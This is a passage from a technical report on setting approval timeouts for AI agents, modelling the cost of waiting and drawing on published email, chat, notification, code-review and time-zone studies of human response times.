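*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed one day of production logs from a coding agent, covering 35,037 sessions. The median session was working for 20% of its lifetime. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, though some lasted overnight, and the agent's sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and memory, stayed allocated throughout. The prompt cache expired after five minutes, and 59.4% of sessions lost it at least once. At Claude Opus 4.6 prices, these expiries accounted for 31.5% of the sessions' estimated cost. Cache expiry is therefore a large part of the cost of running the agent, even though it costs little compared with an analyst's idle time.

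In *TraceLab*, Zhu and colleagues analyze their own daily use of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, across 4,265 sessions by 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. Waiting for the human took up 92.3% of session time. Much of that came from sessions left open for hours or days, and the share falls to 64.3% if each gap is capped at an hour. The median gap was 1.4 minutes, and one in ten was longer than 20.6 minutes. They estimate that keeping the cache through these gaps would have saved at most 12.8% of the bill. That is well below the figure from Chang and colleagues, who count every cache expiry, including those during other kinds of pause.

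Neither study separates approval requests from other pauses. The pauses in the production logs include waits for subagents and for the user's next instruction. The gaps in *TraceLab* end with the user's next message, so they include time the user spent reading, thinking and sleeping. A long gap may do little harm, since often nobody needs the next result yet.

Zhu and colleagues come closer to measuring waits for approval. For 253,391 actions by Codex, they subtracted the time each action spent running from the total time it took. The remainder, which includes any wait for permission as well as technical overhead, added up to 77.8 hours, or 18.6% of the total time. The median remainder was 0.13 seconds, 90% were under a quarter of a second, and 1% were ten seconds or more. A person can't read and approve a command in a quarter of a second, so people can have approved at most about a tenth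 of these actions by hand. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals explain some of the longest remainders, but they can't confirm this from their data.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) gives some idea of how much delay users of deployed agents will accept. The survey collected 306 responses from people who build agents, and the main results are based on the 86 about systems in production or pilot use. One question asked for the longest acceptable time from start to finish for a result. Of the 53 people who answered it, 66% allowed minutes or longer and 17% had set no limit yet. Pan and colleagues don't say whether the 66% includes the 17%, and they note that the sample probably skews towards people in their own professional networks.

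These figures concern the agent's own speed, not approval waits. A team that accepts a ten-minute result hasn't said how long its agent may wait for approval. The 17% also aren't comparable with the harnesses that Joshi found waiting without a limit, since those were waiting for approvals. The interviews are a bit more helpful. In 15 of the 20 cases, the agent could work in the background, often on a job that would take a person hours, while the other five needed real-time responses. For most of those 15, the first minutes of a wait probably do little harm. But the waits may be frequent, because 68% of the deployed agents in the survey ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in.

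### Urgency and severity

Urgency is how fast the wait cost rises, in dollars per minute. Severity is how much harm a wrong decision could do. Teams often combine the two in one "priority" label, which is a mistake here because urgency calls for a shorter timeout, while severity calls for a longer one, but only if the fallback could cause the harm. A team that gives all its "critical" requests a short timeout may be excluding people from the decisions that most need their review.

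Suppose an agent asks to delete ten years of archived customer contracts, which cost $50 a month to store and have no backup. Deleting the wrong ones could be disastrous, but waiting costs about seven cents an hour. The request is serious but not urgent, so it can stay open for weeks.

Suppose a courier is at the door, charging $1 a minute to wait, while the agent asks whether to pay $12 extra for same-day delivery. The request is urgent but minor. If a wrong choice costs $12 and replies follow the falling pattern, the agent should decide for itself after two minutes.

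Some requests are urgent but could also do serious harm if carried out by mistake. For example, an agent that suspects an intruder on the payment server might ask to shut it down. Every minute of delay could leak more customer data, but a needless shutdown would stop all sales. Because these risks conflict, getting an answer sooner, for instance by asking several people at once, helps more than adjusting the timeout.

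### Four shapes of wait cost

A single figure per minute is often too simple, because the cost of waiting can grow in different ways.

A flat cost doesn't grow with time. After five minutes, for example, rebuilding the cache costs $1.96 whether the agent waits another minute or another day. Once the agent has incurred a flat cost, that cost gives it no reason to stop waiting. If there are no other costs, it should wait as long as someone might still answer, and a timeout is useful only for clearing out requests no one will answer. The agent might want to stop just before incurring the cost, but only if the answer is worth about two dollars or less.

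A steady cost, like that of the idle analysts, adds the same amount every minute. With the falling reply rate, doubling that cost from $2 to $4 a minute shortens the best timeout from 140 minutes to 65. If the reply rate is constant, the best choice is still either not to wait at all or to wait until someone replies.

An accelerating cost rises faster the longer the agent waits. Suppose the agent has paused the processing of new orders, one more order gets stuck each minute, and every stuck order costs two cents a minute in complaints and cancellations. After *t* minutes the cost is rising by 0.02*t* dollars a minute. With the falling reply rate and a $300 answer, the agent should stop when:

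300/(*t* + 10) = 0.02*t*

This gives a wait of about 118 minutes, by which time the delay has cost $138, or an average of $1.18 a minute. A company that treated this average as a steady cost would make its agent wait 245 minutes, about twice as long as it should.

The fourth shape is a jump at a hard deadline. Waiting does little or no harm until a certain moment and then a great deal all at once, such as when a filing window closes or an auction ends. The stopping rule is of little use here because it is based only on the next minute of waiting, which looks harmless until it is too late, so the agent has to count back from the deadline instead.

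### Counting back from a deadline

Suppose the auditors must have the sales report by 18:00, and missing that deadline costs the company $5,000. If the engineer doesn't answer, the fallback is to leave the 300 records alone and build the report with a filter that excludes them, which takes 40 minutes. The company wants a 10-minute margin in case something goes wrong. The latest time for the timer to fire is:

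18:00 − 40 minutes − 10 minutes = 17:10

The agent asked at 16:00, so the timeout can be at most 70 minutes. This limit doesn't depend on how quickly people reply. Even if the engineers typically take three hours to answer, the timer must fire by 17:10, and the agent will usually use the fallback. With the falling reply rate, 87.5% of requests would have an answer by 17:10.

Reply times can still make the timeout shorter than the deadline allows. The agent should use the stopping rule to calculate the best timeout, then stop waiting at that time or at the deadline, whichever comes first. If waiting costs a steady $2 a minute, the rule gives 18:20, which is after the deadline, so the agent should stop at the deadline. At $6 a minute, the rule gives 16:40, well before the deadline, so the agent should stop then.

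The schedule must also leave time to carry out the approved action. If deleting the records and rebuilding the tables takes 60 minutes, an approval after 16:50 comes too late to meet the deadline with the same margin, so there is usually no point in waiting for one. Escalation steps need time too. If the engineer keeps her 45 minutes, her deputy has 25 minutes before 17:10 instead of 75.

The margin should reflect how much the fallback's running time varies. If one run in twenty takes 55 minutes instead of 40, a 10-minute margin misses the deadline about 5% of the time, at an average cost of $250. At 17:10 the response rate in the example is 1 in 80 per minute, so another minute of waiting for a $300 answer is worth $3.75. Starting the fallback a minute earlier is therefore worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of missing the deadline by more than 0.075 percentage points ($3.75 divided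 by the $5,000 cost of a missed deadline).

The company should store this limit as a time of day, not a number of minutes. If a busy system doesn't deliver the request until 16:20 and the 70 minutes start then, the timer fires at 17:30 and the report is ten minutes late. A request that goes out after 17:10 leaves no time to wait, so the agent should start the fallback immediately.

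## How quickly people answer requests

The stopping rule also requires the response rate, which depends on who receives the requests. There is very little public data on how long people take to approve an agent's action. The closest figures come from email, chat, phone notifications and code review.

### Email and chat

The largest study, *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015), analysed 187 million messages between pairs of Yahoo Mail users who had each replied to the other at least five times. The most common reply time was two minutes and the median was 47 minutes. Over 90% of replies came within a day, but the mean reply time was about 19 hours (1,157 minutes).

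The median reply time was 28 minutes from phones and 62 minutes from desktop computers. Emails with attachments took 56 minutes to get a reply, compared with 32 minutes for those without, so a request with a list of 300 records may well get a slower answer than a one-line question. Teenagers had a median of 13 minutes, and people over 50 had a median of 47. When Kooti and colleagues tried to predict reply times from 83 features, the replier's own past median was the most useful. A company with several approvers should therefore look at each person's record before giving them all the same timeout.

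People reply to chat much faster. Avrahami and Hudson (2006), in *Responsiveness in Instant Messaging*, recorded over 90,000 messages to and from 16 students and research staff, most of whom took part for about a month. Half of the incoming messages got a response within 15 seconds and 92% within five minutes, but most of these messages were part of a conversation already under way. An approval request is more like a message that opens a conversation, which Avrahami and Hudson defined as one arriving more than five minutes after the participant last wrote to the sender. Of the 3,805 such messages, half got a response within 37 seconds and 72% within five minutes, but a quarter still had none after ten minutes.

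Avrahami and Hudson predicted whether an opening message would get a response within five minutes with 89.4% accuracy, compared with 72% for always guessing yes. The most useful signs included mouse movement, typing and the program the person was using. So an agent that can detect whether its approver is at the keyboard could set a much better timeout than one that has only the average response pattern, if the approver agrees to share that information.

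The way a message appears on the screen also affects how quickly people respond. In *IM Waiting* (Avrahami, Fussell and Hudson, 2008), a follow-up study of 19 people, new messages opened in front of some participants' other work, while others saw only a small blinking icon. This difference affected response speed even more than whether a conversation was already going on. If a company moves its approval requests from a pop-up window to a list in the corner, its old response-time records probably no longer apply.

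### Phone notifications

Phone studies have mostly measured how soon people look at a message. *An In-Situ Study of Mobile Phone Notifications* (Pielot, Church and de Oliveira, 2014) logged 6,854 notifications on 15 people's phones over a week. The median time to view one ranged from 3.5 minutes for chat to 27.7 minutes for email, both at weekends. Putting the phone in silent mode didn't slow people down, apparently because they kept checking it. The study began with 27 participants and dropped 12, many of whom hadn't filled in a daily diary, so the remaining 15 may be more conscientious than most approvers.

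Pielot, Vradi and Park (2018), in *Dismissed! A Detailed Exploration of How Mobile Phone Users Handle Push Notifications*, studied 794,525 notifications received by 278 people in Spain. People opened the app for 64% of notifications about direct messages, but for only 15% of those about email. When they did open it, they did so about equally quickly for all types of notification. The choice of channel may therefore affect how many requests get answered more than how quickly people answer them. But a person who didn't open the app hasn't necessarily ignored the message, since some messages need no reply and people read many emails on a computer.

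### Coding agents and code review

Zhu and colleagues provide more relevant data by measuring the gap before each new message to a coding agent. The median gap was 1.4 minutes, and only 1% lasted longer than 13.9 hours. They also note that the tool Claude Code uses to ask its user a question can take minutes to finish. This is one of the few published signs of how long an agent waits for an answer it has requested, but it is too vague to set a timeout by.

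Code review is probably the closest thing to approving an agent's work, since one person checks a change before it takes effect. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 pull requests (proposals to add code to a project) that agents made and projects accepted in May and June 2026. The median time to acceptance ranged from 11 minutes for OpenAI's Codex to 4.3 hours for Cursor. However, 44% had no human reviewer on GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. Humans reviewed 87.5% of Cursor's pull requests and 38.7% of Codex's, so Codex's median may be shorter partly because fewer of its requests waited for a person. The sample also excludes pull requests that were rejected or forgotten.

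Even good figures on code review might not apply to approvals. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that an agent's actions may leave no trace in the code it produces, and that little is known about whether developers who review code carefully also examine an agent's requested actions closely.

| Source | What it timed | Median | Slower cases | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kooti and colleagues | Email replies, 1.3 million pairs of users | 47 minutes | Over 90% within a day | Left out of the timings |
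| Avrahami and Hudson | Responses to opening chat messages, 16 people | 37 seconds | 75% within 10 minutes | Not reported |
| Pielot and colleagues, 2014 | Viewing a phone notification, 15 people | 3.5 to 27.7 minutes, by type and day | Most within an hour, except email at weekends | Not measured |
| Pielot and colleagues, 2018 | Opening the app after a notification, 278 people | Not reported | Not reported | App not opened for 36% of direct messages and 85% of emails |
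| Zhu and colleagues | Next message to a coding agent, 43 developers | 1.4 minutes | 90% within 20.6 minutes, 99% within 13.9 hours | Left out |
| Amplifying | Accepting an agent's code, 230 pull requests | 11 minutes to 4.3 hours, by agent | Not reported | Left out |

### Many quick replies and a long tail

The medians in the table differ greatly, but the three sets of timings detailed enough to compare all show many replies coming almost at once and a few taking extremely long. In the chat data, one in four opening messages was still waiting for a reply after ten minutes. If participants had answered at a constant rate with the same median of 37 seconds, only about one in 76,000 would still have been waiting.

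The next table gives the average chance per minute of a reply in each period, among messages still unanswered when the period starts. These figures are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Start | Later | Later still | Last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 2.7% (first 15 minutes) | 0.9% (15 to 47 minutes) | 0.3% (47 to 164 minutes) | 0.1% (164 minutes to a day) |
| Opening chat messages | 56% (first minute) | 18% (second minute) | 8% (2 to 5 minutes) | 2.6% (5 to 10 minutes) |
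| Messages to coding agents | 39% (first 1.4 minutes) | 8% (1.4 to 20.6 minutes) | 0.3% (20.6 minutes to 13.9 hours) | |

All three rates fall steeply, so the falling rate is the most realistic of the reply patterns considered earlier, and the constant rate is the least realistic. Part of the fall presumably comes from mixing fast and slow repliers, since a person's past behavior was the best predictor of their email reply times. Messages that arrive at night or on weekends also wait longer, which adds to the tail.

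### Power law or lognormal

Researchers have argued about which formula describes this shape. Barabási (2005) reported in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* that email reply times follow a power law with an exponent of about 1, meaning that the share of replies arriving at time *t* is proportional to 1/*t*. Under this law, about equal numbers of replies take 1 to 10 minutes, 10 to 100 minutes, and 100 to 1,000 minutes.

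Barabási explained this by modeling a person's work as a to-do list. Each task gets a random priority when it joins the list, and the person usually does the highest-priority task next. An important task gets done almost immediately, while an unimportant one can wait a very long time as newer tasks are done first. If approvers work like this, a long silence often means that the request looked unimportant, and explaining more clearly what is at stake might help more than a longer timeout.

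The main alternative to the power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the reply time follows a bell curve. *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns* finds that the sum of two lognormal curves fits the reply times better than a power law. *Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* adds that the power law fits better only over a less than tenfold range of times, and that Barabási's model predicts the wrong kind of curve. Johansen (2018), in *Comment on A.-L. Barabasi, Nature 435 207-211 (2005)*, prefers the power law, partly because he sees no way to interpret the lognormal. His version adds a constant to the elapsed time, because most people don't read an email the moment it arrives.

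The choice of formula for reply times often makes little difference to the timeout. A single lognormal curve with the median and mean that Kooti and colleagues report would put 33% of replies within 15 minutes, 69% within 164 minutes and 91% within a day. The actual figures are 33.5%, 66.6% and over 90%. The curve is wrong at the start, where it puts the most common reply time at five seconds instead of two minutes. A power law with an exponent of 1, cut off below 1.5 minutes and above 25 hours, fits the first few hours about as well.

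With the earlier stopping point of 1 in 150 (a $300 answer and delay at $2 a minute), the lognormal curve gives a timeout of 47 minutes and the power law gives 42. The choice of formula matters more when delay is cheap and the best timeout lies far out in the tail. If delay costs five cents a minute, the lognormal curve gives a timeout of nearly four days, whereas under the power law the agent would wait for every reply, the last of which comes after 25 hours.

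### Why the mean is a poor guide

The same email figures show that a company using the mean would misjudge the usual reply time. On the lognormal curve, the slowest 9% of replies account for 88% of the total waiting time, so the mean reflects a few forgotten emails more than the usual reply. The mean gap in the data from Zhu and colleagues is 46.7 minutes, more than twice as long as 90% of the gaps.

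If the company set the timeout at the mean email reply time, 1,157 minutes, its agent would wait almost four hours on average, and the company would lose about $207 per request compared with using the fallback immediately. With the 47-minute timeout, it would gain about $90 per request.

The company could also set the timeout too short. If it assumes a constant response rate with a mean of 1,157 minutes, it will expect the delay for each answer to cost $2,314. Since the answer is worth only $300, the company would tell the agent not to wait at all and miss out on the $90.

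### Messages that never get a reply

The 47-minute timeout is still too long for most real requests, because the email timings count only messages that got a reply. If the curve is right for those messages but half of all requests never get an answer, the response rate falls to 1 in 150 after 12 minutes instead of 47, for the same reason as in the earlier example with unseen requests.

People answer a much smaller share of their messages when they receive more of them. Kooti and colleagues found that users replied to about 25% of their email on days when they received little, but to less than 5% on days when they received about 100 messages. Much of that email needed no reply, but the share also fell when the researchers counted only messages from people the user had written to before.

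The replies that users did send came faster on busy days. Kooti and colleagues suggest that people who check their inbox often tend to answer whatever arrived most recently. In the queue described earlier, by contrast, a busy approver eventually gets to every request, and all of them wait longer. A company that tracks only its median response time could therefore think its approvers were coping well while they ignored a growing share of the requests.

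A priority list can have the same effect. *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* shows that if a list has no maximum length and tasks arrive faster than the person completes them, the backlog grows steadily. For example, an approver who receives 12 requests an hour and can handle 10 falls behind by two more every hour. If she always picks the most important request, the least important ones may never be answered, however long the timeout is.

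### Seeing a request and deciding on it

Response time includes the time until a person notices the message and the time they take to decide. In the 2014 phone study, the median time to view a chat notification was 6.6 minutes on weekdays, but participants estimated that they replied to only about 62% of chat messages within an hour. Much of the wait seems to come after people have seen the message. In *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails"*, Barabási, Goh and Vazquez plot separate curves for the time since an email arrived and the time since its reader first saw it.

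An agent that knows whether the engineer has seen its request can better decide whether to keep waiting or send a reminder. The best timeout in that example was 52 minutes, but if the software shows after 50 minutes that the engineer has just opened the request, the agent should keep waiting past the timeout, since everyone in the example who sees a request answers it fairly soon. A reminder may help if the engineer hasn't seen the request, but it helps much less if the engineer is still checking the records.

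Some quick responses aren't decisions. Avrahami and Hudson counted a participant's next message to the same person as the response, whatever it said, so a quick "can't talk, in a meeting" counted as a fast response. An agent should treat such a reply as an acknowledgement and keep the approval timeout running.

### Quick approvals that nobody has thought about

Approving a risky action should also take more thought than replying to a friend. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of the prompts are probably for safe commands, but Anthropic suspects that many users click through without reading them. In a survey of software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, while 22.4% refused to give blanket permission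 and wanted the agent to ask every time. Neither source gives response times. If users approve requests out of habit, the response rate would be high but the answers would be less useful.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends looking at approval times together with how often reviewers edit or reject the agent's proposals. It also suggests inserting wrong proposals, intercepting them before they can do harm, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the approval log shows only reflexive acceptance, the company should no longer say that a person approves every important action the agent takes.

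The catch rate can greatly change how long the agent should wait. In the earlier deletion example, if the fallback is to proceed and the engineer catches every bad deletion, her answer is worth $2,000. If she approves everything, her answer is worth nothing, and the agent has no reason to wait for it.

If the fallback is to refuse, an engineer who approves everything leaves the company worse off than if the agent refused without asking. Per request, her approvals gain $90 from the good deletions and lose $2,000 from the bad ones. However quickly she replies, her answer is worth waiting for only if she catches more than 95.5% of the bad deletions.

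## Nights, weekends and time zones

The response rates in the last section are averages across all hours of the day. At three in the morning the rate is close to zero, and it rises again when people start work. A timeout based on the averages can therefore expire before anyone has had a chance to answer.

### Daily and weekly cycles

Kooti and colleagues found that emails received at night got considerably slower replies than those received during working hours, even after allowing for users' time zones. Weekend emails also got slower and shorter replies than weekday ones.

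Code review has a weekly cycle too. In *Predicting the First Response Latency of Maintainers and Contributors in Pull Requests*, Khatoonabadi, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) tried to predict whether the maintainers of 20 large open-source projects would first respond to a proposed change within a day, within a week or later. The day of submission was the most useful predictor, and changes submitted early in the week got faster responses. The hour of submission wasn't among the top five predictors, possibly because the study recorded all times in a single time zone, while maintainers often live in many.

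In *Nudge* (2020), Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues studied 22,875 code changes at Microsoft while building a tool that reminds people about overdue reviews. Changes proposed later in the week took longer to complete, even after the researchers subtracted the 48 weekend hours. The correlation was weak (0.163), though it was the strongest of the 28 they examined. A weekend may delay a review by more than 48 hours, perhaps because reviewers return to a backlog on Monday.

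Nights and weekends may also explain much of the long tail in email. Barabási's explanation was that people put off unimportant tasks. Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009), in *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, propose instead that people write email in sessions, sending several messages in quick succession and then none for a while. The rate at which new sessions start depends on the time of day and the day of the week:

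ρ(*t*) = *N* × *p*_day(*t*) × *p*_week(*t*)

Here *N* is the average number of sessions per week, and the other two terms describe how those sessions are spread over the day and the week.

They tested this model on 83 days of records from 394 email accounts at a European university. At the usual 5% threshold, they rejected their model for one user and a power law for 344. The power law predicted too few gaps of 16 to 32 hours, which are common among people who write on consecutive working days. The test somewhat favours their model, because they grouped emails into sessions to match the observed gaps. They also measured the time between the emails a person sent, not reply time.

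If an engineer has put off a request because it looks unimportant, the chance of an answer keeps falling, but if she has gone home, it recovers when she returns at 09:00. Sixteen hours of silence starting at 17:00 are therefore much weaker evidence that she is ignoring the request than four hours of silence in the middle of a working day.

### Wall clock and working-time clock

A timeout can run on a wall clock, which counts every hour, or on a working-time clock, which counts only the approver's working hours. Suppose the approver works from 09:00 to 17:00 on weekdays, and the agent sends its request on Friday at 17:00, just as she leaves. A 24-hour wall-clock timeout expires on Saturday at 17:00, before she has had any working time to answer. A timeout of 4 working hours is nominally shorter, but it gives her from 09:00 to 13:00 on Monday to answer.

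| Request sent | "24 hours" fires | Working hours she had | "4 working hours" fires | Real time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:00 | Wednesday 10:00 | 8 | Tuesday 14:00 | 4 hours |
| Tuesday 15:00 | Wednesday 15:00 | 8 | Wednesday 11:00 | 20 hours |
| Friday 15:00 | Saturday 15:00 | 2 | Monday 11:00 | 68 hours |
| Friday 17:00 | Saturday 17:00 | 0 | Monday 13:00 | 68 hours |
| Saturday 10:00 | Sunday 10:00 | 0 | Monday 13:00 | 51 hours |

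With the working-time clock, the engineer always has four hours to respond, but the real wait varies from 4 to 68 hours. The delay costs $2 an hour, including hours when the timer is paused, so the total ranges from $8 to $136. An agent therefore also needs a wall-clock limit to cap the cost and meet any deadline. If that limit falls at night or on a weekend, the agent should normally stop waiting at the previous close of business, since the extra hours are unlikely to bring an answer.

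The phrase "24 hours" can mean several things. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) quotes Google's guidance to give review feedback within "24 (working) hours", and guidance from Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, that allows 24 hours, excluding weekends and holidays. For a request sent on Friday at 17:00, Chromium's limit ends on Monday at 17:00. If a timer counts only eight working hours a day, 24 hours end on Wednesday at 17:00. Google probably doesn't mean the later deadline, because its *Speed of Code Reviews* sets a maximum of one business day, meaning "first thing the next morning".

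A working-time clock can also make many timers start at once. If agents send 30 requests over the weekend, all 30 timers start on Monday at 09:00. An engineer who needs five minutes for each will finish at 11:30. With a timeout of two working hours, the last six requests time out at 11:00, before she reaches them.

### How service desks pause their timers

Service desks, the teams that handle requests for help from customers or staff, have long used timers that count only working hours. ServiceNow's *Schedules within SLA* (2026), documentation for software that many service desks use, describes timers for service-level agreements (SLAs), which are promises to respond or finish within a set time. These timers count only the time within a schedule, or run around the clock if the company selects no schedule. In ServiceNow's example, a timer with a 09:00 to 17:00 schedule starts at 14:00, and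 by 09:00 the next weekday it has counted 3 hours, although 19 have passed.

Gorgias, which makes customer-support software, used to run its timers continuously. In *Pause SLA timers outside of business hours* (2025), it announced an option to pause them. With the option on, the timer for a ticket that arrives out of hours doesn't start until the business opens.

These timers need accurate calendars. ServiceNow explains that a schedule needs working hours, exceptions for holidays and a time zone. If Monday is a public holiday and the calendar doesn't include it, the four-hour timeout fires at 13:00 that day, when nobody is at work, instead of on Tuesday. Personal leave is harder to account for because it differs for each approver. Microsoft's reminder tool recognised only weekends and popular public holidays, and one developer complained to Maddila and colleagues about getting a reminder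 while on vacation.

Adding a missing holiday at the last minute may cause new problems. ServiceNow advises companies to create a new schedule for future requests rather than edit one that timers are already using. The running timers stay on the old schedule, so someone has to correct them separately.

Daylight saving time causes smaller errors. The gap from Friday at 17:00 to Monday at 09:00 is normally 64 hours, but 63 when the clocks go forward on the Sunday and 65 when they go back. A program that adds 64 hours restarts the timer at 10:00 in spring and 08:00 in autumn. It should store the local time and the name of the time zone instead. In spring, the United States changes its clocks two or three weeks before Britain, so for those weeks London is four hours ahead of New York instead of five.

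People may also work more slowly just after the clocks go forward. Dickinson and Waddell (2023), in *Productivity losses in the transition to Daylight Saving Time*, found that GitHub activity in the early working hours was lower for up to two weeks afterwards.

A timer can be wrong by most of a working day when the approver travels. If the engineer flies from London to San Francisco, eight hours behind, and her timer stays on London time, four working hours that start at 09:00 in London run from 01:00 to 05:00 where she is. ServiceNow's *Time zones in SLAs* (2025) lists options that include the time zone of the caller, meaning whoever raised the ticket, and that of the task's location. If the caller hasn't chosen a time zone, the software uses the system's time zone. The caller's time zone suits a customer who was promised help during their own business day. For an approval request, though,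 the "caller" is the agent, so the timer needs to use the time zone of the person who will answer.

### Hold until morning or stop at close of day

At 17:00 on Friday, an agent with an unanswered request can use its fallback immediately or hold the request until Monday at 09:00. As with the long meeting in the earlier example, the agent has to compare the cost of the whole gap with what it can gain afterwards. It should hold if:

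hours in the gap × wait cost per hour < chance of an answer afterwards × answer value

If the engineer is certain to answer on Monday at 09:00 and her answer is worth $300, holding at $2 an hour costs $128 and leaves a gain of $172. At $5 an hour it costs $320, which is $20 more than the answer is worth, so the agent should use the fallback on Friday. An ordinary night lasts only 16 hours, so holding is worthwhile at either rate.

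| Gap | Length | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $5 an hour | Holding pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight | 16 hours | $32 | $80 | $18.75 an hour |
| Weekend | 64 hours | $128 | $320 | $4.69 an hour |
| Weekend plus a Monday holiday | 88 hours | $176 | $440 | $3.41 an hour |

An answer on Monday is rarely certain. At $2 an hour, keeping a request open over the weekend saves money only if the chance of an answer is above about 43% ($128 divided by $300). For a single night, the threshold is about 11%. Both thresholds are slightly too low because they leave out the cost of waiting after 09:00.

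The 24-hour wall-clock timeout does badly at either rate. At $2 an hour, the agent spends $48 waiting until Saturday and then gives up, though waiting until Monday would have gained $172. At $5 an hour, it spends $120 when it should have stopped on Friday.

The wait cost can also change when people go home. In the earlier database request, two idle analysts accounted for $120 of the $121 hourly cost. The analysts don't work on weekends either, so holding the request from Friday to Monday costs about $64, for the reserved machine and the model's cached context. A company that used the daytime rate would estimate $7,744 and never hold anything. Other costs continue all night, such as orders lost because customers see an error page, and some shops lose the most on weekends.

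An answer can lose most of its value overnight if the facts change. Given the 10% chance each hour that one of the 300 records changes, a request sent at 17:00 has only a 19% chance of still being accurate at 09:00. The $300 answer is then worth about $56 on average, less than the $80 it costs to hold the request overnight at $5 an hour. After a weekend it is worth almost nothing. The agent can avoid most of this loss by checking the records again just before 09:00 and updating the request before the engineer reads it.

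### The 72-hour rule

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports several hundred open-source projects, says votes should generally stay open for at least 72 hours so that everyone concerned can take part "regardless of their geographic location". The clock keeps running through nights and weekends, but 72 hours is long enough to outlast most weekends. The foundation's guidance for its Incubator, where new projects start, gives the same minimum and encourages longer periods for complex or contentious proposals.

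Apache's 72-hour voting period gives anyone who works from 09:00 to 17:00 on weekdays at least eight working hours to vote, wherever they live. On weekdays, 24 hours would be enough for every time zone, and the other 48 hours exactly cover a weekend. A Monday holiday breaks this guarantee, because a vote that opens at 17:00 on Friday closes at 17:00 on Monday, before these workers return. This probably matters less for Apache than for a company, since many people contribute to open-source projects in their spare time.

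Apache's member elections stay open for a little over 40 hours, and voting typically closes on a Thursday. Because this schedule avoids the weekend, members in every time zone have at least one full working day to vote.

Apache also lets silence count as agreement in some cases, which it calls "lazy consensus". In its example, a developer announces a bug fix and will add it to the project if nobody objects within three days. This is an approval timeout that defaults to "proceed", and Apache doesn't allow it for code changes in projects that require a review first. A non-urgent bug fix can wait three days, but for an agent whose delay costs $2 a minute, the same wait would cost $8,640.

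### Passing requests between regions

A company with offices in several time zones can avoid most overnight waits. When the engineer leaves at 17:00 in London, it is 09:00 in San Francisco. If a colleague there answers within an hour, the agent saves 15 hours of waiting, worth $30 at $2 an hour. But if the colleague knows the database less well and his answer is worth $250, which is $50 less than the engineer's, the loss exceeds the saving and the agent should wait for the engineer. On a Friday, passing the request on saves 63 hours, or $126, so the colleague should get it.

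Adding an office in Singapore would cover every hour of a winter weekday. The weekend gap would then run from Friday evening in San Francisco to Monday morning in Singapore, which is 48 hours instead of 64. At $5 an hour, holding a request over the weekend would cost $240 instead of $320, so it would become worthwhile for an answer worth $300. In summer, when London and San Francisco move their clocks forward but Singapore doesn't, all three offices would be closed for an hour each day.

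Handing requests over works badly if the approver has to ask questions. Chromium's *Minimizing Review Lag Across Time Zones* warns that a single exchange can take 24 hours. It asks reviewers to suggest an acceptable solution instead of just raising a problem, and to approve a change that needs only minor fixes. A reviewer who agrees with the general approach can leave the details to someone in the author's time zone. For the database request, the agent could list the 300 records with the reason for deleting each. The engineer could then approve the deletion on condition that a colleague in San Francisco checks the list.

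*The Effects of Temporal Distance on Intra-Firm Communication* (Chauvin, Choudhury and Pan Fang, 2020) used clock changes, which move some offices further apart in time but not others, to measure the effect of losing shared working hours. The study followed over 12,000 employees of a large multinational for 12 weeks. Pairs of colleagues who lost one or two shared hours communicated 9.4% less. Calls, meetings and live chat fell by 11%, while email did not change significantly. This is fairly encouraging for approval requests, which usually arrive as messages, as long as approvers can understand them without a call.

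Some employees made up for the lost hours in their own time. Those with less routine jobs did 18% more of their live communication outside working hours, so the evening response rate isn't always zero. Chauvin, Choudhury and Fang (2024), in *Working around the clock*, also found that women, and employees in countries with stricter limits on working hours, did less of this. A timeout that relies on evening replies would therefore expire more often on requests to these groups.

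### Forecasting when someone is available

An agent could use a forecast of when its approver will be back instead of a fixed schedule. Horvitz, Koch and colleagues (2002) built such a system, Coordinate, at Microsoft. It recorded when people used their computers and combined this with their calendars, the time of day, the day of the week and how long they had already been away. It then used similar past cases to estimate the chance that a person would return by a given time.

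An earlier system by the same group used forecasts in place of a timeout. By default, it could send an urgent email to the user's phone after it had gone unread for 30 minutes. With forecasting, the user could have it send the email immediately if there was at least an 85% chance that they would be away for a chosen length of time. An agent could escalate requests the same way. If the engineer has probably left for the day, it makes little sense to wait 45 minutes before asking her deputy.

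Coordinate also estimated whether the user would attend each meeting in the calendar, which can change the forecast a lot. Suppose the engineer has a 5% chance of answering within half an hour if she is in a meeting, and an 88% chance if she skips it. If she attends 64% of her meetings, her chance of answering is 35%. For a meeting she attends 95% of the time, the chance falls to 9%, and the agent should probably ask someone else.

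Horvitz and colleagues tested the meeting forecasts on one user's calendar, with 559 appointments for training and 100 for testing. The system predicted attendance correctly 92% of the time, compared with about 64% for always guessing that the user would attend. It predicted whether the user rated a meeting's interruptibility as low, medium or high correctly 81% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common level. These results are good, but they come from a single person. The paper gives no accuracy figures for return times, which an agent would need most.

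Forecasts of response times have been much less accurate. Kooti and colleagues put email reply times in the right category 58.8% of the time, compared with about 35% for their baseline. Khatoonabadi and colleagues scored 0.64 on average on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. At Microsoft, Maddila and colleagues predicted completion times with an average error of 32.6 hours, only slightly better than the 36.4 hours from predicting the average time for every change. It is therefore hard to predict exactly when the engineer will answer, but her calendar may already show that she won't answer before Monday.

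## Response targets in on-call paging

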